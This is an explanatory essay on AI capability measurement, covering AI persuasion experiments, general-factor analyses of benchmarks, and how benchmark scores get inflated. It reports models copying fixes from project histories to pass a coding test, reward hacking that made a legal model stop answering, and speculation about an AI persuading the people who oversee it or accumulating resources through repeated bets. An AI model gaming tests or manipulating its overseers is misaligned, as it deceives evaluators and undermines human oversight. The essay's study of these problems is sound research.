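Some critics of the idea of superintelligence attribute to equipment much of the power that others attribute to superior thinking. On their view, a machine with ordinary reasoning could do enormous damage if it worked at electronic speed, remembered everything and controlled a power grid. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It compares humans with chimpanzees, noting that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

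The two views are compatible because intelligence and equipment multiply each other's effects, as intelligence and culture do. A chemist without a laboratory, for example, discovers very little. Which of them matters more in a given case depends on which is scarcer. A hospital AI that already outperforms the doctors is limited more by what it is permitted to do than by its intelligence.

### Individual and national IQ

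Patel does think intelligence matters a great deal to groups. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a country's prosperity. Jones says people in high-scoring countries save more, cooperate more and can manage production processes in which one mistake ruins the product. Much of the benefit of a person's intelligence therefore goes to other people. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

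A stronger correlation between countries is not in itself evidence that intelligence benefits others. If a person's income depended a little on their own IQ and mostly on luck, and nobody's IQ affected anyone else, the luck would average out over millions of people. The average incomes of countries would then follow their average IQs almost perfectly, even though the correlation between individuals would be low.

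The size of the effect per IQ point, which averaging doesn't change, could reveal a benefit to others. Jones also finds that one extra point is associated with about 1% more pay for an individual, but one extra point in the national average is associated with roughly 6% higher living standards.

The national averages are unreliable. Many studies take them from collections begun by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. In their 2002 book, Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for 81 countries and guessed the averages of another 104 from those of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in Spain with developmental disabilities. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010, they found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. Wicherts's team put the average for sub-Saharan Africa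 at about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. The team also warned that the tests may not measure the same thing there as in Europe. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear concluded in 2022 that the collections do not provide accurate or comparable measures of ability.

Better data would not settle whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Schooling raises test scores, and rich countries can afford more schooling, so prosperity may explain much of the relation. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used international school tests, which have much better samples, and also found that countries with higher scores grew faster. But those tests measure what schools teach, so the results reflect education at least as much as intelligence.

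Laboratory games provide cleaner evidence for one part of Jones's theory. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos divided people into groups by their scores on a reasoning test. Within each group, people repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation began at similar rates, then rose to nearly 100% in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. So there is decent evidence that intelligence helps groups to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it explains why some countries are rich. The Trevithick example doesn't strengthen the evidence about countries, because nobody gave IQ tests to the British or their rivals in 1800.

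### Can one AI act like a society?

Patel's view of groups leads him to expect that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that AI could come to dominate the economy, but he disagrees about how, since he doesn't picture a single AI outthinking everyone.

Some of Patel's readers think this difference hardly matters. One wrote that although a lone human on the savannah isn't very powerful, a large group is, and that a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and share memories between copies. Another argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that human societies have to combine the talents of different people. A brilliant physicist may be an idiot about politics, and a president may not realise what physics and technology would allow him to do with his authority. An AI trained on suitable data could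 understand both subjects, and thousands of copies could pursue the same plan.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI will have the wrong skills, but a less complete answer to the claim about authority. A thousand copies of a president would have the president's skills but not the office, because voters and courts grant that to one person. Copies also need computers, which somebody has to pay for or steal. And they are likely to share blind spots, whereas people in a society can often catch one another's mistakes. Patel's automated firms could avoid some of these difficulties, because a firm can earn money, hire people and sign contracts without anyone voting for it.

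The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would need to be only slightly but consistently better than people. It uses a version of the video game Dota 2 in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A champion rated 12,000 points above an ordinary player would have odds of 3⁸ to one, or 6,561 to one. That is much more than a slight advantage, but small advantages do accumulate when contests are frequent.

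Suppose an AI owns 1% of the world's resources and repeatedly bets a tenth of that initial amount against the rest of the world, until one side owns everything. With a 50% chance of winning each bet, the AI ends up with everything 1% of the time. With a 51% chance, it does so about 33% of the time. If each bet is ten times as large, so that losing the first one would ruin it, the figure drops to 4%. A small edge therefore helps an agent much more if it can make many small bets. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the world keeps betting on the same terms. A government that is losing can stop playing or change the law, because it has the authority that Patel describes.

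### Persuasion

An AI without authority might gain it by persuading people who have it, and experiments can measure how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked online participants how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and answered again. Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. On the same measure, elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI systems about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

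Many of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost this lead only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims.

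These results support the view that much of the AI's persuasive power comes from its equipment, in this case its speed, since it only tied with the coached debaters when slowed to human speed. People who want to win an argument have no reason to slow an AI down, so the explanation makes little difference to how persuasive current systems are, but it matters more for forecasts. If the advantage comes mostly from supplying more claims per minute, making a model more intelligent might add less than making it faster, at least until readers can't take in any more.

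Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p. The donations were real behaviour, but they cost participants little, and many people give to charity unprompted. The result is therefore a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

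The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

A campaign could try to make up for this with repeated conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether these would sustain the effect or add to it. Even a very persuasive system might have little influence over people who are using it for something else.

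Getting an audience is a separate problem from convincing it. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments were paid volunteers, whereas a political campaign has to compete for attention. Large companies, parties and governments already have the money and channels to reach people, so Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen them. Developers could also gain power, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. But cheap persuasion might equally help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

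An AI pursuing its own goals might not need a large audience, because it could try to influence the few people who check its work and decide what it may do. They already read what it writes, so it would not have to compete for their attention. But they would know they were dealing with an AI, have reasons to distrust it, and stand to lose much more than £1. None of these experiments tested persuasion under those conditions.

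## Do AI systems have one general ability that tests can measure?

An AI that wins arguments against champion debaters may or may not be good at designing drugs or running a company. People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, and Spearman's *g* summarises that pattern. If AI systems show a similar pattern, we can learn a lot from a few benchmarks about how a system will do on untested tasks; otherwise, each benchmark score is evidence of little beyond performance on that benchmark.

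### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Suppose three companies each release one model in 2024 and another in 2026. These are their invented scores on three benchmarks:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 42 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| B (2024) | 24 | 42 | 24 | 30 |
| C (2024) | 24 | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| D (2026) | 82 | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| E (2026) | 64 | 82 | 64 | 70 |
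| F (2026) | 64 | 64 | 82 | 70 |

Principal component analysis, a simpler relative of Spearman's method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. The analyst first rescales each of the three benchmarks to have a variance of 1, for a total of 3. Every pair of benchmarks in this table correlates at 0.77, so the best weights are equal, and the first component ranks models by their average rescaled score. When the squares of the weights add up to 1, this component has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.77, or 2.54, which is 85% of the total.

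The factor is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks, because it reflects only that all three companies' models improved at everything between 2024 and 2026. Among models from the same year, the averages are identical, and a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark loses to one of them on each of the others. The table would look the same whether a single underlying faculty grew or each company spent two years working on coding, maths and vision separately.

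### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Real tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty, because developers rarely run new models on old, easy benchmarks or old models on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It adapts a method from educational testing that puts students who sat different exams on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

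The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. If *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

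Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, while one with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near 145 but worse at separating models far above or far below it, because those models all score close to 100% or close to 0%.

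The formula determines only the models' relative positions, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on this scale, as they do with IQ.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Models without that training have gained about 6 points a year.

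### How much does one number explain?

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the first principal component captured about half the variance in the data behind the index. In human mental tests, the first component usually captures 40% to 60%. All the benchmarks in Burnham's main list had similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30. However, he filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make abilities look more closely related than they are.

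Ho and colleagues got higher figures. Their capability number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But they had used these benchmarks to fit the formula. As a harder test, they used capability to predict the time horizon, which had played no part in the fit. The evaluation organisation METR bases this measure on how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. Epoch has since added time horizons to the index, so they are no longer an independent check on it.

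Release dates inflate all of these figures, as they did in the invented table. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with a difference of only about 0.1 between pairs from the same field and pairs from different fields. But METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Someone choosing between models released in the same few months needs to know the correlation among those models, which may be much lower.

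The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the index without adding any new information. An index built mostly from maths and coding tests will make models that are good at maths and coding look generally capable.

### One faculty or many separate efforts?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language models' scores is largely a stand-in for model size, the number of internal values (parameters) that training adjusts. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, whose brains are all roughly similar in size, so the method doesn't account for size separately and treats its effects as an ability. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence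 scores, and the model allows for some measurement error. He applied it to results from a public leaderboard covering varied reasoning and language tasks. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities were better than a competing method at predicting scores on tasks he had left out.

Size probably isn't the whole explanation, though. David Ilić analysed two leaderboards in 2023, one with 1,232 models, and found a general factor that explained 85% of the variation but correlated only 0.49 with size. Even a factor with an obvious cause can be a real general ability. For example, age explains much of the difference between five-year-olds and ten-year-olds on any set of tests, and ten-year-olds really are more capable at nearly everything.

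Researchers disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's result with another 2023 analysis, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the conflict partly to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough range of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different range.

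Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want many skills and developers pay for the work on each. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, looked like evidence for the contingent world. Early language models looked like evidence for the deep one, because training them to predict web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

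Burnham's second principal component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Its weights are positive for tests of long computer tasks and negative for tests of vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models did not become equally good at maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same pattern in later models, though the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of the general index.

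This is weak evidence, as Burnham says, because the second component was barely distinguishable from noise. He gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would need less if training on one task improved all the others. But they might buy the data even if it also improved performance on other tasks. A better test would check whether the general factor predicts scores on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what the training data contains.

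The two worlds differ most in what they imply about untested tasks. In the deep world, a jump in maths scores would be a reason to expect better strategy and persuasion, whereas in the contingent world it would mainly be a sign that someone had paid to improve the system's maths.

### Does "intelligence" name one thing in AI?

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make better AI systems at an increasing pace, against the charge that it treats intelligence as a perfect, abstract essence. He replied that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. One of his examples was the 0.72 correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT.

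He also argued that researchers who treat intelligence as one general thing build better AI. The "bitter lesson" in his title comes from computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that general methods using more computing power keep beating programs with built-in human expertise.

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares IQ to an imaginary "football quotient" that adds up a person's skill at dribbling, shooting and so on. The total would help a lot in predicting who is good at football and might help somewhat in predicting who is good at basketball, although two players with the same total could have very different strengths. Such totals work for people because nearly everyone has the same basic equipment, including vision, long-term memory and control over their movements. AI systems have no such shared equipment. GPT-4, for example,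 would have done very well on a written test about football but could not have taken the practical one. The reply therefore concludes that there is no sensible answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

One commenter accepted that AI systems might have no equivalent of *g* "besides raw amount of computation", but thought computation was a huge exception. Most recent progress had come from training similar designs with more data and computing power, which improved many skills together. The commenter also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion would be only slightly weaker if intelligence were a bundle of abilities.

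The commenter's view of AI design has held up better. The reply listed long-term memory, vision and tool use among things a language model might lack, and developers have since added forms of all three to leading models. Most of these models still couldn't play football, but they now have much more in common with one another, so comparing them on one scale makes more sense than it did in 2023. But developers had to add these abilities deliberately, as we would expect in Burnham's contingent world.

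A set of separate abilities could bring great power if it included the right ones. But each ability would need its own evidence. Success in maths would be much better evidence of an AI's ability to do research than of its ability to win allies.

### Giving IQ tests to machines

In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult IQ test. It scored a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of people. Yet it couldn't work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google tested several models on parts of a similar test. Most reached at least the 99.5th percentile for working memory and did nearly as well on verbal comprehension. On visual reasoning, the models that could process images ranked between the 0.1th and the 10th percentile.

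These results are accurate as ranks, but like a pass in a bar examination, they imply less about a machine than about a person. Most people can hold only about seven digits in mind, and those who can repeat more of them backwards also tend to reason better. A language model has the whole list in its input, so repeating it backwards is a different task. The comparison therefore lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires the same score to reflect the same ability in both groups. Measurement invariance seems to fail even between generations of people, in the rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect.

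People and AI models can also differ so much in which tests they find hard that no single scale fits both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) compares AI models with groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model scores about 95%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, most people score nearly perfectly, while many models do badly. A single index would need one order of difficulty for the two tests, but the science test is harder than the puzzles for people and easier for many models.

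The researchers replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy QA (older question-answering tests). The four-capability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index, though part of the gain may come from including people. In most runs of the analysis, the best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on fluid intelligence.

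The evidence for the four abilities is limited. Only 6% of the table's cells contained scores, and the analysis produced a consistent set of abilities only after the Policy Lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The human lead on the older tests is also an artefact, because nobody had run the most characteristic of those tests on recent models.

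### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

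Many benchmarks reuse exams designed for humans. The AIME, an American school maths competition, bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A model that solves them may still make mistakes with larger numbers. The review is better evidence that researchers seldom check their benchmarks than that most benchmarks are bad. A benchmark may be valid even when evidence of its validity is missing, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

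In 2025, Ahmed Alaa and colleagues compared language models' scores on medical exam questions with the models' performance on tasks drawn from real patients' records. The exam scores did not predict the clinical performance. This was a small demonstration in one field, but it tested whether a hospital could use exam scores to judge how well a model would do clinical work. Exam questions usually supply the relevant facts in one tidy paragraph, while anyone using a patient's record has to find them among years of notes.

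Other scores do predict results on new tests, within limits. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. The translations were in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and the models also took tests written in those languages. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the researchers checked whether MMLU scores predicted local scores better than model size and language skill already did. MMLU scores clearly did so in four of seven comparisons and marginally in two more. The evidence was strongest for Swedish university entrance and professional exams.

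It added nothing detectable for questions about Swedish people and events. That test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may partly explain the result. The results suggest that a benchmark score contains information beyond a model's size, but is most useful for predicting performance on similar material.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues try to make such predictions without assuming a single ability. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), they wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A language model then rated about 16,000 questions on every scale. The researchers compared these ratings with 15 models' answers to estimate how demanding a question each model could handle on each scale.

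The ratings predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, even on benchmarks that the researchers had held back. They also revealed hidden demands, such as the specialised knowledge required by a civil service exam that researchers use to test logical reasoning. The method can therefore show when a score partly reflects something other than the ability in a benchmark's name. But it predicts answers to test questions, so it doesn't address the gap that Alaa and colleagues found between exams and patients' records.

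### Uneven and unreliable ability

Benchmark results usually reflect a model near its best. Epoch, for example, takes the highest score from a model's various settings. Scores can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically altered models' scores. Human exams rarely repeat a question in different words, so Bean and colleagues recommend adding such variations to benchmarks.

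Two models with the same score may differ in how consistent they are. Suppose each gets 97% on a set of easy questions. The first always misses the same 3%, so it would still get 97% if it had to answer correctly five times in a row to get credit for a question. The second has an independent 3% chance of error each time it answers any question, so it would get only about 86% under the stricter rule. Users can learn which questions not to give the first model, but the second could make a mistake on any question.

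## What happens to a benchmark when developers train for it?

AI developers compete on benchmark scores. They can raise their scores by making better models, but scores can also rise faster than capability. The model may have seen the test questions during training, or practised on very similar ones. The developer may have tried many versions and published only the best result. Or the model's answers may satisfy the grader without doing the task the grader is supposed to check.

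### Four ways to gain points

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains its questions or answers. Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train on much of the public internet, and many benchmarks come from there. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) recounts how Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later.

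OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a newer case, involving a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible because the hidden tests required details missing from the task descriptions. In one task, the code had to use a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included the fact that the software had gained this parameter in about version 4.1, and a prediction that hidden tests would check for it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, and earlier models probably remembered some of the same answers, so we can't attribute the whole rise to memory.

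A developer can also train on questions similar to those in the test, without using the test questions themselves. AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI companies commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such practice can help. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, but varied the share of training examples that came from the Arena. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers to 500 Arena questions against those of a fixed rival. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the copy trained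 on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

Singh and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the gains were specific to the Arena. Arena visitors want helpful conversation, which MMLU doesn't test, so training for the Arena may have made the model better at conversation in general. A fairer check would have tested the model in conversations with a different group of people.

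The same team found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't like. To see how much luck could add to a score when a company tests several versions, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

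Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 20 points from luck alone. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, which is a small difference in quality but enough to overtake several rivals. Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing the best would also have selected partly for real quality. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because one passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions and another puts it at 50 points for 20 versions. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this.

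A model can also pass a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' own records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. More often, a model doesn't cheat, but its solution passes the test without being good enough for the people who would have to use it. The best measurement of this gap between passing and being usable comes from SWE-bench Verified.

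### Pushing on a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman at OpenAI, reported the first careful measurement of the effect. Their experiment let them optimize harder for a score step by step and check the true quality at each point, which nobody can do with an ordinary benchmark. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its ratings, which they called gold ratings, as the truth. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then selected or trained for answers that a proxy rated highly, and measured how the gold rating changed.

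The gold rating rose at first, then fell while the proxy's rating kept climbing. The researchers applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's ratings gradually change the language model itself. The improvement in the gold rating, *R*, followed these formulas:

*best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)*

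Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25 (invented numbers), quality would peak when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000 answers would give only two-thirds of the peak improvement, and 24 million would give none. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

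Larger proxies gave better results, as did training them on more comparisons, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold rating the model reached at a given distance from that behaviour.

If the proxy's only errors had been normally distributed noise, unrelated to quality, the gold rating would have risen more slowly than the proxy's but never fallen. Gao and his colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The experiment probably misses some real problems, because the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warn that their formulas may fail for models that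 can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in some training methods that learn directly from people's choices, even though they have no separate reward model to serve as a proxy. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fit these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can push with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement was roughly proportional to

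*√min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, pushing harder gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 improves the best achievable result by only about 17%.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked the correlation between a proxy reward and the correctness of a model's answers while training it on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. It climbed steadily during training, while the share of correct answers on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%. The share fell mostly because the model stopped giving answers. It answered 90% of the questions before training and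 11% afterwards.

The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02, so the reward seems to have been a poor measure of correctness from the start. The texts also grew until they reached a length limit, which may have cut off the final line where the model was supposed to put its answer. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once. Their result shows what happens when a reward doesn't track correctness, but the OpenAI experiment is much better evidence that a useful measure can become unreliable.

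### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI programming after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Some hidden tests then check that the fix solves the problem, which they do by failing on the old code and passing once it is solved. Others check that everything else still works. Some tests in the original SWE-bench of 2023 rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

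Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks had flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers had reviewed each task. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.

That percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones its model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

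OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task given only its ID number. Reciting a fix doesn't prove that a model relied on it during the test, but OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. The company concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had a motive to retire the test, since Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI published the evidence against its own model too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

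METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the tests also accepted a lot of unsatisfactory work. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The automated tests had passed 265 of these changes.

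The maintainers would have accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that passed. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness with human fixes, METR estimates that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass, which lowers the models' scores by 24 percentage points on average. Some rejected changes were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem.

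The AI models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The study does show that a model scoring 60% can't necessarily resolve 60% of real problems unaided.

The gap between automated test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law, because a test that had always been too lenient would also produce one. Goodhart's law implies that the gap should widen as developers aim at the score. METR did find that the test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate. But the difference could be chance, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR counted only models that led the field at release.

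When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass, so not all of them lower the maximum score. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If so, the highest score a model could get without cheating is between 76% and 85%, and the best models may have reached it within those eight months.

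Cognition, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried to build maintainers' judgement into its FrontierCode benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grader combines hidden tests with the maintainers' marking scheme, which also covers style and the project's conventions.

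Developers can train for a marking scheme too, and will probably buy practice tasks that use similar ones. That should damage the benchmark less than training for the old tests, because a model that learns to meet more of the maintainers' requirements also learns to write code they would accept. The damage will come from whatever the scheme leaves out.

### What happens when researchers rebuild a test

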